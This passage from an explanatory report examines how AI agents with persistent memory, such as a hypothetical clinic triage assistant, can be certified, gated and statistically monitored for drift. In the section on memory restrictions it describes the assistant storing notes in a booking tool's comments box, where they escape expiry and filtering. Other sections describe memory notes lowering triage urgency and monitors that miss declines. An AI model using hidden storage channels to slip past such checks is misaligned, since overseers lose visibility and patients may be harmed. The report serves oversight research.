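Removing the nurse is the clearest reason to treat the assistant as modified. It also conflicts with a rule of thumb that Nannini and colleagues say the Spanish authority has adopted from security engineering. Under that rule, an agent without human oversight should not do all three of the following: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and take actions that affect people. The assistant reads messages from anyone who writes in, sees medical records, and now books appointments and sends replies without the nurse who originally checked its drafts before they reached patients.

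If the practice has become the provider by removing the nurse, it becomes responsible for the whole modified system, including the effects of the notes.

Now suppose only the memory has changed, while the nurse still approves every reply and the practice has added no tools. If the provider tested realistic sets of notes and the assistant still meets its stated limits, the change is not a substantial modification. Booking the man with chest tightness for Thursday may still be a mistake, and the provider and the practice should correct it by changing the notes or the rules for using them. If the provider tested only an empty memory and wrote that the assistant "learns the practice's preferences", a lasting change in how it triages chest pain should count as unforeseen. The provider would then be responsible for the reassessment, because the staff used the memory as the provider intended. This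 is the better reading of the Act, but a provider could reasonably defend the narrower one until the Commission or a court rules it out.

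## Can a certificate cover a range of states instead of one version?

A provider that tests the clinic assistant with many different memories can write an assessment that ordinary use does not immediately make out of date. The provider must then keep the assistant within the tested range and be able to prove it has done so. Engineers can limit what the state may contain, keep records of the state, enforce some rules in code outside the model, and test with memories like those the assistant will have in real clinics. Each method has a drawback and a typical way of failing.

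### Limiting what the state may contain

For memory, the provider starts by listing the kinds of note the assistant may store and who may write each kind. Where it can, it replaces free text with fixed fields, because even one line of free text has too many possible contents to list. Suppose a patient's profile has six fields, such as preferred contact method and need for an interpreter, and each field has four possible values. That makes $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible profiles, few enough for automated tests to try them all.

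Expiry dates limit how much memory builds up. The clinic's memory gained about 4,000 notes in six months, or 22 a day. If every note expired after 90 days, the total would level off at about 2,000. Memory designs that kept only recent material were also safer in the experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues.

A reset goes further and returns the whole memory to a tested copy, perhaps every night. The original test results then apply again each morning, but the reset also deletes corrections. If a receptionist tells the assistant on Tuesday that the hospital has changed its phone number, the assistant will have the old number again on Wednesday.

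The provider can also keep the tool catalogue fixed and use separate code to block calls to any other tool. Fixing the names alone is not enough, because a tool's owner can change how it works, as the records company did when it dropped discontinued medicines from its summaries. The provider can detect such changes only if somebody thought to check for them. For example, it could keep a dummy patient in the records system who stopped taking a blood thinner in March, and check every morning that the summary still mentions the drug.

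Restrictions on memory can also fail if the assistant can store information elsewhere. If the booking tool has a comments box, the assistant might write "usually reflux" there and read it back at the next visit. The comment would then serve as a memory that never expires and that no filter inspects, so the provider has to find every place where the assistant can both write and read.

All of this makes the assistant less useful. The strict memory filter in *PersistBench*, for example, removed most of the benefit of memory. A field for preferred contact method can't hold a note such as "ring her daughter first, she won't answer unknown numbers".

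The most drastic restriction is to forbid learning altogether. European aviation guidance distinguishes models that developers freeze after training from models that keep learning in service. The clinic assistant would count as frozen because its weights never change, so this distinction doesn't account for its memory. A more helpful idea comes from EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, which wants evidence that an AI system performs safely "within its declared operational domain", as well as control of its configuration. For the clinic assistant, the declared domain could include the permitted kinds of note.

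The aviation guidance is still developing. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, open for comment until 12 August. EASA says the new issue adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. Reinforcement learning is a way of training a model, so including it does not mean EASA accepts learning in service. A separate proposal for detailed rules dates from November 2025, and comments on it closed in March. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to those comments.

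### Recording the state

A useful snapshot contains the model version and its settings, the system prompt, every note and document, the search index, the tool versions, the permissions and the filters. It also needs the date, because expiry rules and phrases like "since last week" depend on it. Software then computes a hash for each part, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. An assessor can compare fingerprints to tell whether a clinic's assistant is in a state that somebody has tested, though a match does not mean that the state is safe.

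Snapshots also let an engineer replay a decision. The engineer loads the state from the day in question, supplies the tool results recorded at the time, and sends the same message many times, then removes one note and repeats the test. Suppose the assistant classes the chest pain message as routine in 180 of 200 runs with all its notes, but in only 20 of 200 without the note about reflux. That note probably caused most of the change. Nannini and colleagues want providers to treat runtime state as "versioned architecture" so that decisions can be replayed this way.

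Replay can't always identify what caused a mistake. If either of two notes is enough to cause it, removing them one at a time won't prevent it. The replayed assistant may also send a tool a query that the original never sent, so there is no recorded response to return. And once a vendor retires a hosted model, nobody can replay its decisions.

Vehicle regulators already tie approvals to a recorded software configuration. Under UN Regulation 156 on software updates, manufacturers give the software relevant to each type approval an identification number, called an RXSWIN. Steering software, for example, has the number RX79SWIN, after UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). Manufacturers must be able to show which software versions each number covers, and must assess whether each update affects the approval or requires an extension of it, according to the software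 company itemis. Authorities also audit how manufacturers manage updates, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the British procedure.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations has since adopted a revised version, the "01 series", by 42 votes to none. Under the interpretation it summarises, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles needs a number for every type approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned.

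A single version number would not work for the clinic assistant because its memory changes about 22 times a day. The provider could use a version number for the parts that change through releases, including the rules about what memory may hold, and a separate fingerprint for each snapshot of the notes. The certificate would name the version number and describe the range of notes it covers.

### Checking each change to memory

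A snapshot shows what the assistant remembers, but not whether each note was added properly. To check that, the system needs a record of who wrote each note, when, and from what source. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to check such records whenever an agent's stored state changes.

The agent submits its old state, its proposed new state and a signed record of the change, called a "witness". The verifier applies the listed edits to the old state and checks that they produce exactly the new one. It also checks that whoever made the change had permission, that the cited sources exist and match, that past events are still there, and that protected rules are intact. Any contradiction makes the change INVALID. If there is no contradiction but required evidence is missing, it is INDETERMINATE. It is VALID only if every check passes.

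Suppose the assistant tries to store its note about reflux. Without a source, the note would be indeterminate and would be held outside the active memory. If the assistant cited two genuine entries in the patient's record that supported the note, it would be valid.

He and Yu also prove that inspecting the new memory is not enough to tell whether a change was authorised, because an authorised and an unauthorised change can produce exactly the same memory.

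They tested their program on synthetic records covering 24 kinds of change, such as learning a fact, rewriting history or forging a receipt. Of the 576 standard records held back for testing, 240 described valid changes, 240 described invalid ones and 96 had gaps in the evidence. The program gave the right verdict on all of them. A simple comparison of the text before and after each change accepted 60% of the invalid changes and rejected 21% of the valid ones. A check took about 6 milliseconds by default and about 420 milliseconds with 1,024 records in each stored component, not counting the time to fetch evidence.

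The perfect score mainly shows that the program follows its specification, because the policy it enforces also determined the correct answers. He and Yu did not run a real agent. To test moving an agent to a new model, they changed the model's name in a record without running either model. They also did not compare the program with an existing system that had the same evidence and rules, a comparison they say is necessary.

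The larger gap is that the verifier checks only whether a change is legitimate, and a note with a genuine source can still lead to a bad decision. The reflux note and the note about the Thursday heart clinic could both pass, though together they may delay care for a man with heart disease. Some properties hold across a series of valid changes. For example, if no single change deletes past events, no series of changes does. But a rule that performance may fall by no more than two points at each step does not limit the total fall, as the earlier recruitment example showed. He and Yu leave such limits to separate analysis.

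### Keeping snapshots of patients' data

Privacy limits the use of snapshots much more than storage does. If each of 4,000 notes has 300 characters, a snapshot of the notes takes up 1.2 megabytes. Nightly snapshots from 400 clinics would need about 175 gigabytes a year, which is inexpensive to store. But every snapshot is another copy of patients' details. If a patient asks the clinic to erase a note after six months, the note may also be in 180 old snapshots.

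He and Yu's design allows an authorised "tombstone" to replace a deleted event, preserving its place and time in the history but not its content. An assessor could then confirm that somebody deleted a note properly, but could no longer replay the state exactly. Even a fingerprint can reveal something about a short note, because anyone who suspects that a patient has a particular illness could write the likely note, hash it and look for a match. The software should therefore add a secret random value to the note before hashing it.

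A clinic could keep full snapshots for 90 days and then delete them. It could investigate most incidents in that time, but not a complaint that arrived in the fifth month. Alternatively, it could replace the real notes with invented ones that produce the same test results, and keep those indefinitely. The assessor would need to confirm that the results match before the clinic deletes the originals.

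### Enforcing limits outside the model

Some rules can hold whatever the assistant remembers, if ordinary software enforces them between the model and the outside world. Let $A$ be the set of permitted actions and $G$ the checking code, or gate, which lets a permitted action through and replaces any other with a safe one, such as asking a nurse. In the notation used earlier,

$$G(f(x, s)) \in A \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } s$$

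The state $s$ can change what the model proposes, but not what $G$ allows through. An engineer can prove this by examining $G$, without testing any memories. Nannini and colleagues likewise treat enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the generative model as a central cybersecurity problem for providers.

The guarantee fails if the assistant can bypass the gate, or if the gate relies on something the assistant can write. A gate that searched the notes for "this patient's replies need no approval" would make the rule depend on memory again. The guarantee can also fail if the assistant revises a draft at 9:05 that a nurse approved at 9:00, because the approval no longer covers the text. The gate can block the revised draft by storing a hash of the approved text and checking the final version against it just before sending.

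Permissions and dose ceilings suit this method because the gate can check each action using a few facts. Suppose the assistant could propose paracetamol for adults, with a limit of 4 grams a day. The gate would need only the patient's age, the dose and the number of doses, and it would block anything above the limit in every state. A dose within the limit could still be wrong for a patient with liver disease.

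The quality of advice is harder to check because the gate would need a right answer to compare it with. If ordinary code could reliably identify urgent messages, the clinic would not need a language model to sort them. A simple rule about chest pain would flag a message containing the word "chest", but miss one from a patient who writes that it feels as if someone is sitting on him.

Fairness is hard for a different reason, which is that it depends on many decisions together, while the gate checks one at a time. Giving one woman a Thursday appointment may be sensible, but it doesn't show whether women generally wait longer than men with the same symptoms. Code could enforce equal shares of same-day appointments for men and women, but that would be unfair in a month when one group had more emergencies.

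Code can, however, stop memory from making triage worse in one particular way. The clinic could run the model twice on each message, once with its notes and once without, and have the gate act on the more urgent classification. The clinic would then miss an urgent message only if both runs missed it, so

$$P(\text{missed under this rule}) \le P(\text{missed with an empty memory})$$

whatever the notes say. A low rate of missed emergencies in fresh tests would therefore still hold in month six, provided that the incoming messages, prompt, documents and tools still matched those in the tests. The price is twice as many model runs and an assistant that can never use its memory to lower a patient's priority. If the notes would safely have done this for five patients a day, the clinic must find about 1,250 extra same-day appointments a year.

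### Reducing an agent's powers when conditions change

The limits in these examples are fixed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes limits that tighten when the evidence for trusting an agent stops applying. A piece of evidence $e$, such as a test report, counts at time $t$ only if

$$\mathrm{Valid}(e, t) \;\land\; \mathrm{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

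where $X_t$ is the current condition of the agent and its surroundings. A test report from March may be genuine and sound, and therefore valid, but describe conditions that no longer hold. Software works out which claims the remaining evidence supports. A policy then turns those claims into permissions, which can never exceed a ceiling set by the agent's owner.

A test report for the clinic assistant might cover memories of up to 5,000 notes. When the assistant stored note 5,001, the report would stop applying, and the assistant might lose permission to book appointments but still be allowed to draft replies. This is a practical way to use a certificate for a range of states, because leaving the range has an immediate effect.

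Shajari built a prototype around a trading agent with a simulated broker. In normal markets, the agent could place orders of up to $10,000 by itself, below its owner's ceiling of $30,000. When the test switched the market to a condition that the evidence did not cover, the agent could no longer trade live and could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. It regained its powers when the market returned to normal. With the same evidence but a more risk-tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live up to $5,000, so the evidence alone does not determine how much freedom an agent should have.

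In other tests, the gate blocked types of trade that the owner had not authorised, and replacing the model reduced the agent's powers. The gate also rejected an order that arrived after a change in permissions, even though the system had approved it before the change. Recalculating permissions is clearly fast, taking under 4 microseconds in a benchmark that used a different configuration and left out model calls, networks and storage.

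These tests show that the program follows its rules in scenarios that Shajari constructed. The tests supplied the state of the market as a variable, so the prototype did not have to recognise a disruption itself. An agent that updates its own memory and skills, which is the case closest to the clinic assistant, appears only as an illustration.

Much depends on which changes somebody has listed as relevant. In one test, a new colour theme for the dashboard correctly left the agent's permissions unchanged, because no evidence depended on it. A dangerous change that nobody had listed would also leave them unchanged. If the clinic's provider listed every new note as relevant, the assistant might lose powers many times a day, but if it listed only the number and kinds of notes, the reflux note would go unnoticed. Shajari also accepts that writing a requirement into the system does not guarantee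 that it will be met when software cannot reliably observe or enforce it, and says this applies to many social and ethical requirements.

### Testing on realistic histories

Claims about quality still have to be based on tests with memories like those in use. The provider can copy real memories from pilot clinics, with permission, or create synthetic ones by simulating patients and staff, letting the assistant write its own notes over several simulated months, and saving copies of its memory along the way. It can then test the saved copies as Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested those from their simulated medical office. It has to repeat the simulation for each new model.

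Simulated people are often more orderly than real ones, like the cooperative user in the experiments by Laban and colleagues. A real clinic may have a temporary doctor who contradicts the senior one, and a receptionist who saves a joke as an instruction. The provider can check for this by setting aside some real memories and testing the assistant on them too. If the assistant misses 3% of urgent messages with synthetic memories but 9% with the real ones, the simulation has left out something important. Even real memories can make the assistant look too reliable, because pilot clinics may be better organised than later customers.

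Suppose the provider tests memories from 40 clinics chosen at random, and the assistant meets the standard with all of them. The 95% upper bound on the share of clinics where it would fall short is still

$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 7\%$$

or nearly 30 of 400 clinics. Only testing more clinics would lower this figure.

### A sample certificate for the clinic assistant

A certificate that combined these methods might have the following scope. The numbers are illustrative.

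| Part of the scope | Wording |
|---|---|
| Product | Configuration 3.2, which fixes the model version, system prompt, tool versions, memory rules and gate code |
| Covered states | Up to 5,000 notes, none older than 180 days, of four kinds: contact preferences, symptoms and their outcomes, staff working hours, and facts about the practice. One current protocol for each condition. Messages in English from adults |
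| Tested performance | Recognises at least 95% of urgent messages on average, across memories from 40 randomly chosen clinics |
| Excluded states | Notes that tell the assistant how to sort messages; notes imported from another product; any added tool; any other model version; conflicting protocols |
| Enforced limits | No reply leaves without a nurse's approval of that exact text. Notes can raise a message's urgency but never lower it. The assistant can offer appointments but not cancel them. Expired notes are inaccessible |
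| Unproved properties | Whether stored facts are true; whether replies give good advice; whether patient groups get equal treatment; how well the assistant performs at a clinic whose memory nobody has tested |

The enforced limits offer stronger protection than the excluded states. Code can reliably stop a reply that has no approval, but keeping out notes about sorting messages requires a filter that recognises them, and a filter will miss some. For example, "Dr Shah likes to see stable patients on Thursdays" looks like a note about working hours but works as a triage rule. The limit on lowering urgency is partly meant to contain such mistakes.

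The clinic gives up a lot in return. The senior doctor can no longer tell the assistant to send stable patients to the Thursday heart clinic. Instead, the doctor would have to ask the provider to add a rule to the gate code, which might take weeks. Staff also have to approve routine replies that the assistant could probably have sent safely.

Under this certificate, the man with chest tightness would probably get a same-day appointment again. With its notes, the assistant would still class his message as routine, but without them it would class it as urgent, as it did on the first day. The gate would use the more urgent result. The nurse could still read the note about reflux alongside the draft reply and decide whether the man could wait until Thursday.

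## How can monitoring tell a real change in behaviour from chance?

Suppose the clinic assistant's certificate allows it to mishandle 1% of sessions, where a session is one message and its handling, and a clinician grades 100 sessions a week. An assistant that fails at exactly this rate will still produce three or more failures in about 8% of weeks. An alarm set at three failures would therefore go off roughly four times a year when nothing had changed, and a much higher setting could miss a real decline for months.

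### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, provided the analyst tests only once, at a time chosen beforehand. Testing after every batch of results and stopping at the first significant one makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another opportunity for one. Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows how quickly the false alarm rate grows with repeated testing.

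| Number of 5% tests on accumulating data | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Dividing the 5% by the number of tests would control the error, but the provider would need to know in advance how many tests it will run. This correction would also make the monitor less sensitive than necessary, because successive tests share most of their data and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that simple corrections ignore this.

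Some AI monitoring raises false alarms because it repeats a test designed to be run once. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common practice in which software runs a significance test at the 5% level on recent results after every new observation. In simulated streams where nothing had changed, this practice raised false alarms in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking, raised them in 3%.

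### A running score

One of the oldest sequential tests, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two failure rates. Let $p_0$ be the highest rate the provider allows and $p_1$ a higher rate that it wants to detect. The monitor keeps a score $M$ that starts at 1 and changes after every graded session:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times \begin{cases} p_1/p_0 & \text{after a failure} \\ (1-p_1)/(1-p_0) & \text{after a success} \end{cases}$$

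The score measures how much better $p_1$ explains the results so far than $p_0$ does. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm that the provider will accept. Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets out, guarantees that

$$P\left(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

as long as the assistant stays within its limit. The guarantee covers the monitor's whole life, however often anyone looks at the score.

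A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or losing games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The score behaves like the gambler's money. If the next session fails with probability $p$, the score's expected multiplier is

$$p\,\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p)\,\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

This equals 1 when $p = p_0$ and is smaller when $p$ is smaller, so the score cannot grow on average while the assistant stays within its limit.

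The sessions can depend on one another as long as the probability of failure in each session, given everything that happened before it, is at most $p_0$, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also notes. Allowing this dependence suits an assistant with memory, because a note from one session can affect the next.

But the condition is stricter than requiring an average failure rate of $p_0$. Suppose a bad note makes the assistant fail in 20% of sessions for two days before someone deletes it. The assistant's failure rate for the year might still be 0.5%, but the 5% guarantee would not cover an alarm on those two days, though few clinics would call that alarm false.

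### The test with numbers

Let $p_0$ be 1%, $p_1$ 2% and $\alpha$ 5%. Each failure then doubles the score, each success multiplies it by $0.98/0.99 \approx 0.99$, and the alarm level is 20. Five failures in the first five sessions would raise an alarm, because $2^5 = 32$. Over 1,000 sessions, 10 failures would leave the score at about 0.04, 15 at about 1.5, and 20 at about 50, by which point the alarm would have gone off.

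It is easiest to calculate the average time to detection from the logarithm of the score. If the true failure rate is 2%, each session adds on average

$$0.02 \ln 2 + 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039$$

The logarithm of the score has to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 770 graded sessions. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that, for independent data, no test with the same protection against false alarms can have an average delay shorter than that. The real average for this test is nearer 830, because the score usually jumps past 20. At two minutes a session, a clinician would spend about 26 hours grading 770 sessions.

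The same test would need only about 50 sessions to detect a failure rate of 10%. But the score tends to rise only when the true failure rate is above about 1.44%, so a lasting increase to 1.3% would probably go unnoticed. The provider could set $p_1$ to 1.3%, but detecting that rate would take about 7,200 graded sessions on average.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the assistant's behaviour has changed. The test compares the assistant's failure rate with the permitted rate, not with its own earlier rate, so an assistant that had failed 2% of the time since its first day would also trigger an alarm.

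### Changes that come late

The longer the assistant works well at first, the longer the monitor takes to detect a later change. After 1,000 sessions at the permitted 1% failure rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.04. If the failure rate then doubles, the score has to rise from there, so detection takes about 1,560 sessions instead of 770.

A common remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But each reset gives the score another opportunity to reach the alarm level by luck, so the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm. The guarantee is then about the average time before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that restarting scores can control this average even when the data are not independent. With an alarm level of 10,000, for example, an assistant within its limit would run for at least 10,000 sessions on average before a false alarm. Detecting a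 rise to 2% would take at most about 2,400 sessions on average. Without resets, detection would take longer than that once the assistant had worked well for about 2,000 sessions before the rise.

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm often slows detection (*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, 2026). For an assistant that a clinic expects to use for years, the restarting score seems the better choice, since staff can investigate an occasional false alarm.

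### One bad clinic among fifty

A provider with many customers might combine all their results to get answers sooner. Suppose 50 clinics use the assistant equally often. At one of them it fails 10% of the time, and at the others 1%. The combined rate is

$$\frac{0.10 + 49 \times 0.01}{50} = 1.18\%$$

This is below 1.44%, so the combined score tends to fall and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. Even a test designed to detect a rate of exactly 1.18% would need more than 19,000 graded sessions on average.

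The provider can keep a separate score for each clinic instead. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) describes methods that do this while controlling errors across all the scores together. The simplest correction multiplies the alarm level by the number of clinics, so for 50 clinics it rises from 20 to 1,000. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The bad clinic's score would reach 1,000 after about 115 of its own sessions. The provider doesn't know which clinic is bad, so it has to grade about 115 sessions at each, or 5,750 in all, still far fewer than 19,000.

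The higher alarm level makes small increases in the failure rate harder to detect. A clinic where the rate had risen to 2% would need about 1,770 graded sessions to detect the change, instead of 770.

Pooling scores across topics causes the same problem. In one of Li's experiments, an AI system's answers got worse on only one topic. A monitor with separate scores for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor that combined all topics never did, even with a larger budget for careful grading. The clinic assistant's provider might therefore want separate scores for children, chest complaints or messages in poor English, though every additional score raises the alarm level again.

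### Late and missing labels

All these figures are numbers of graded sessions, and finding out whether the assistant was right can take time. Suppose the clinic handles 300 messages a week, a clinician grades 100 of them, and it takes four weeks to learn what was wrong with each patient. The 770 messages to be graded take nearly eight weeks to arrive, and the result for the last one comes four weeks later. By then the assistant has handled about 3,500 messages and, at a 2% failure rate, mishandled about 70, twice the permitted number.

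Some outcomes never become known. If the assistant calls a message urgent and a doctor treats the patient the same day, nobody learns what would have happened without treatment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) calls this a particular problem in clinical settings and notes that leaving a comparison group untreated may be unethical. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) offers methods for measuring performance when treatment interferes with outcomes, but assumes that outcomes are visible immediately. For triage, the provider could ask clinicians whether the message should have counted as urgent, given what the patient wrote. This avoids waiting for outcomes, but it measures agreement with clinicians rather than what happened to patients.

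Missing labels can also hide a decline. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, but half the patients whose messages the assistant mishandled go to hospital and never report back. If the clinic learns the outcomes of all the remaining sessions, it will record a failure rate of about 1%, and the score will fall. The provider should randomly select which sessions to grade and then follow up on any missing outcomes.

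Another way to save time is to combine a few human grades with many from a machine. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the human grades to correct the machine's errors:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{machine rate on ungraded cases} + (\text{human rate} - \text{machine rate on graded cases})$$

For example, suppose an automated grader finds failures in 3% of 1,500 answers that no person has checked. On another 100 answers, the grader finds 2 failures but people find 4, so its failure rate there is 2 percentage points too low. Adding those 2 points to the 3% gives an estimate of 5%. This correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the grader is poor, though a poor grader makes the estimate less precise.

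In one experiment, researchers monitored a small language model answering questions from standard tests, with one human label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. They started adding harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The method combining human labels with an AI grader raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for human labels alone, and its false alarms stayed below the 15% target. This modest gain was larger with a better grader. In a related comparison, the alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small open model.

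Other methods, such as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), estimate errors instead of using labels from live use. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guarantees of such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Even a few human grades are therefore valuable.

### When the grader changes

An automated grader is often a language model that another company hosts, so it can change without notice. If the new version is stricter, the assistant's scores will fall even though the assistant has not changed. A more lenient version is probably worse, because it could hide a real decline.

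To tell a change in the product from a change in the automated grader, Li uses a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current grader keeps marking these old answers alongside new ones. Since the old answers and their human grades stay the same, a lasting shift in the gap between human and machine grades must come from the grader. One sequential test monitors this gap and another monitors the product. If both raise an alarm at around the same time, the method attributes the change to the grader, because the evidence that the product has changed is no longer reliable.

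In the experiments, the grader re-marked one of 200 old answers after every fifth new item. When Li replaced the grading model with an actual newer version that was slightly more lenient, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product's monitor looked only for falling scores. When the grader had just 50 old answers and re-marked them a quarter as often, the method detected the change in 7% of runs.

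In a harder test, a stricter grading prompt made the chatbot appear to get worse. After Li allowed more time between the two alarms, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the chatbot in the other ten.

The human grades can also go out of date, for instance after a new guideline on chest complaints, and people will then have to grade the set again.

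### Replaying fixed cases

Instead of waiting for outcomes, the provider can test a copy of the clinic's current snapshot on a fixed set of messages with agreed answers. Because the messages stay the same, a change in the clinic's patients can't be the cause of a different result. The copy must discard anything it learns during the test.

The provider also needs to know how often the assistant classifies the same message differently by chance. Suppose the provider runs 1,000 messages through the first-day snapshot twice and 30 of them get a different classification the second time. If the current snapshot classifies 90 differently from the first-day one, the change of state probably explains most of the extra 60. Some of the changes may be improvements, so someone has to compare them with the agreed answers.

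*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) allows three results when testing for a change in behaviour: pass, fail and inconclusive. An inconclusive result means that the tester needs more runs, and it avoids passing an agent just because a small test found nothing. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence was strong enough cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments with five models and three kinds of task.

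Replays can also detect a change in the underlying model. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests to a hosted model at regular intervals and compared the spread of answers with an earlier sample. They tested five kinds of change, including a new model version and a compressed copy of the same model. Their monitor detected four at the next replay, but took 18 replays to detect the fifth, a small reduction in the randomness of the model's word choice.

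Such changes are common in commercial services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports a similar check of 53 services. The check detected that one company had begun answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter model with a different model twice the size, and the company's public change log confirmed this.

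These checks are cheap and very sensitive, but they show only that a model has changed, not whether it has become worse at triage. Their requests also don't include a clinic's notes, so the checks would miss any change in the assistant's memory.

Even a replay on the clinic's own snapshot can leave part of the memory untested. A test message from an invented patient might bring up the note about the Thursday heart clinic, which applies to everyone, but it would not bring up the note about reflux, which belongs to one real patient. To test patient-specific notes, the provider has to replay messages from real patients or add invented patients whose notes resemble real ones. A fixed set of test messages also goes out of date as patients ask about new things, so replays can supplement the grading of live sessions but can't replace it.

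### Small losses that add up

A monitor should also compare each version with a fixed baseline, because small permitted losses can add up, as they did in the recruitment example. If the intensive care alarm detects 90% of emergencies and each update may detect up to three percentage points fewer than the previous version, ten updates that each lose two points would all pass, and the alarm would then detect only 70%.

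Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be almost as good as the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) used simulations to test whether the FDA's 2019 proposal for approving changes in advance could cause the same problem. In the simulations, a manufacturer proposed a new diagnostic model at each step, and an automatic policy used newly collected patient data to decide whether to approve it. An update was acceptable if neither its sensitivity nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) fell by more than five percentage points and at least one of them improved.

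In the main simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the approved model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated with each update, so both declined over time. The table shows averages over 50 runs of 200 steps each.

| Approval policy | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.9% | 71.5% |
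| Compare with the original model | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved model, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved model, and allow more approvals after proven improvements | 78.2% | 77.7% |

Comparing updates only with the last approved model let through about nine per run and lowered both measures by roughly seven points. Approving every update would eventually have produced a useless model.

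Comparing with the original model worked well here but failed in another simulation, where the proposed models improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The original model was weak, at about 70% on both measures, so a model much worse than the current one could still pass. The policy of comparing with the original finished at about 75%, while the other policies that tested updates reached about 80%. Comparing with both the original and the latest version, as the FDA recommends, is safer than either comparison alone, but small losses could still slowly cancel earlier improvements.

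When every proposed model was a large improvement, the two stricter policies approved updates more slowly, and average performance over the run was one to two points lower than under the policy that compared only with the last model. Their protection also depends on patients and data staying much the same. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms this limitation and looks for policies that work when the data change.

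The simulated manufacturer at least tested every update, whereas the clinic assistant adds about 22 untested notes a day. A monitor that compares each month only with the month before could therefore miss a long decline. But a fixed baseline causes trouble if the assistant is supposed to learn. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated a group of agents that stored one another's answers. When the monitor's limits came from an early period, it raised repeated alarms as the agents learned new facts. Basing the limits on recent behaviour largely stopped these alarms, but the monitor then missed a gradual deterioration. The researchers suspect every monitor faces this trade-off.

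The clinic's provider can reduce the conflict by measuring failures rather than every change in behaviour. The assistant may then learn new phone numbers and a different tone without affecting the score, while the limit remains the 1% of mishandled sessions set in the original assessment.

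## What should trigger a new evaluation?

A re-evaluation trigger is a defined event, date or measurement that obliges someone to test or assess a system again. One such trigger is an alarm from a monitor, but by then the clinic assistant has already mishandled a number of messages. Most certification schemes therefore also use triggers that can act earlier, such as a new software version or a scheduled date. A trigger works only if the person who must act on it can see it happen, and with an AI agent the provider, the clinic and the suppliers each see different things.

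### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component change | New models, prompts, filters and tool versions | Growing memory; suppliers' unannounced changes | Whoever makes the change |
| Elapsed time | Slow changes that nobody noticed, including memory | Anything that goes wrong between two dates | Anyone |
| Measured drift | A lasting fall in performance, whatever the cause | Small declines, and failures that nobody grades | The provider, with data from the clinic |
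| Incident | Failures that no test anticipated | Harm that nobody connects with the system | Patients and staff; the provider only if they report it |
| New use or user group | Requests unlike those in the original tests | Use that shifts a little at a time | Clinic staff; the provider if it may read the logs |
| New capability from tools or scaffolding | Actions the system could not take before | New combinations of tools it already had | Whoever connects the tool or changes the surrounding software |

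A new version of the calendar tool changes a component, while the booking tool gave the assistant a new capability. Engineers can easily mistake one kind of change for the other. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a workflow change that looked like a minor technical improvement made a coding system refuse far fewer malicious requests.

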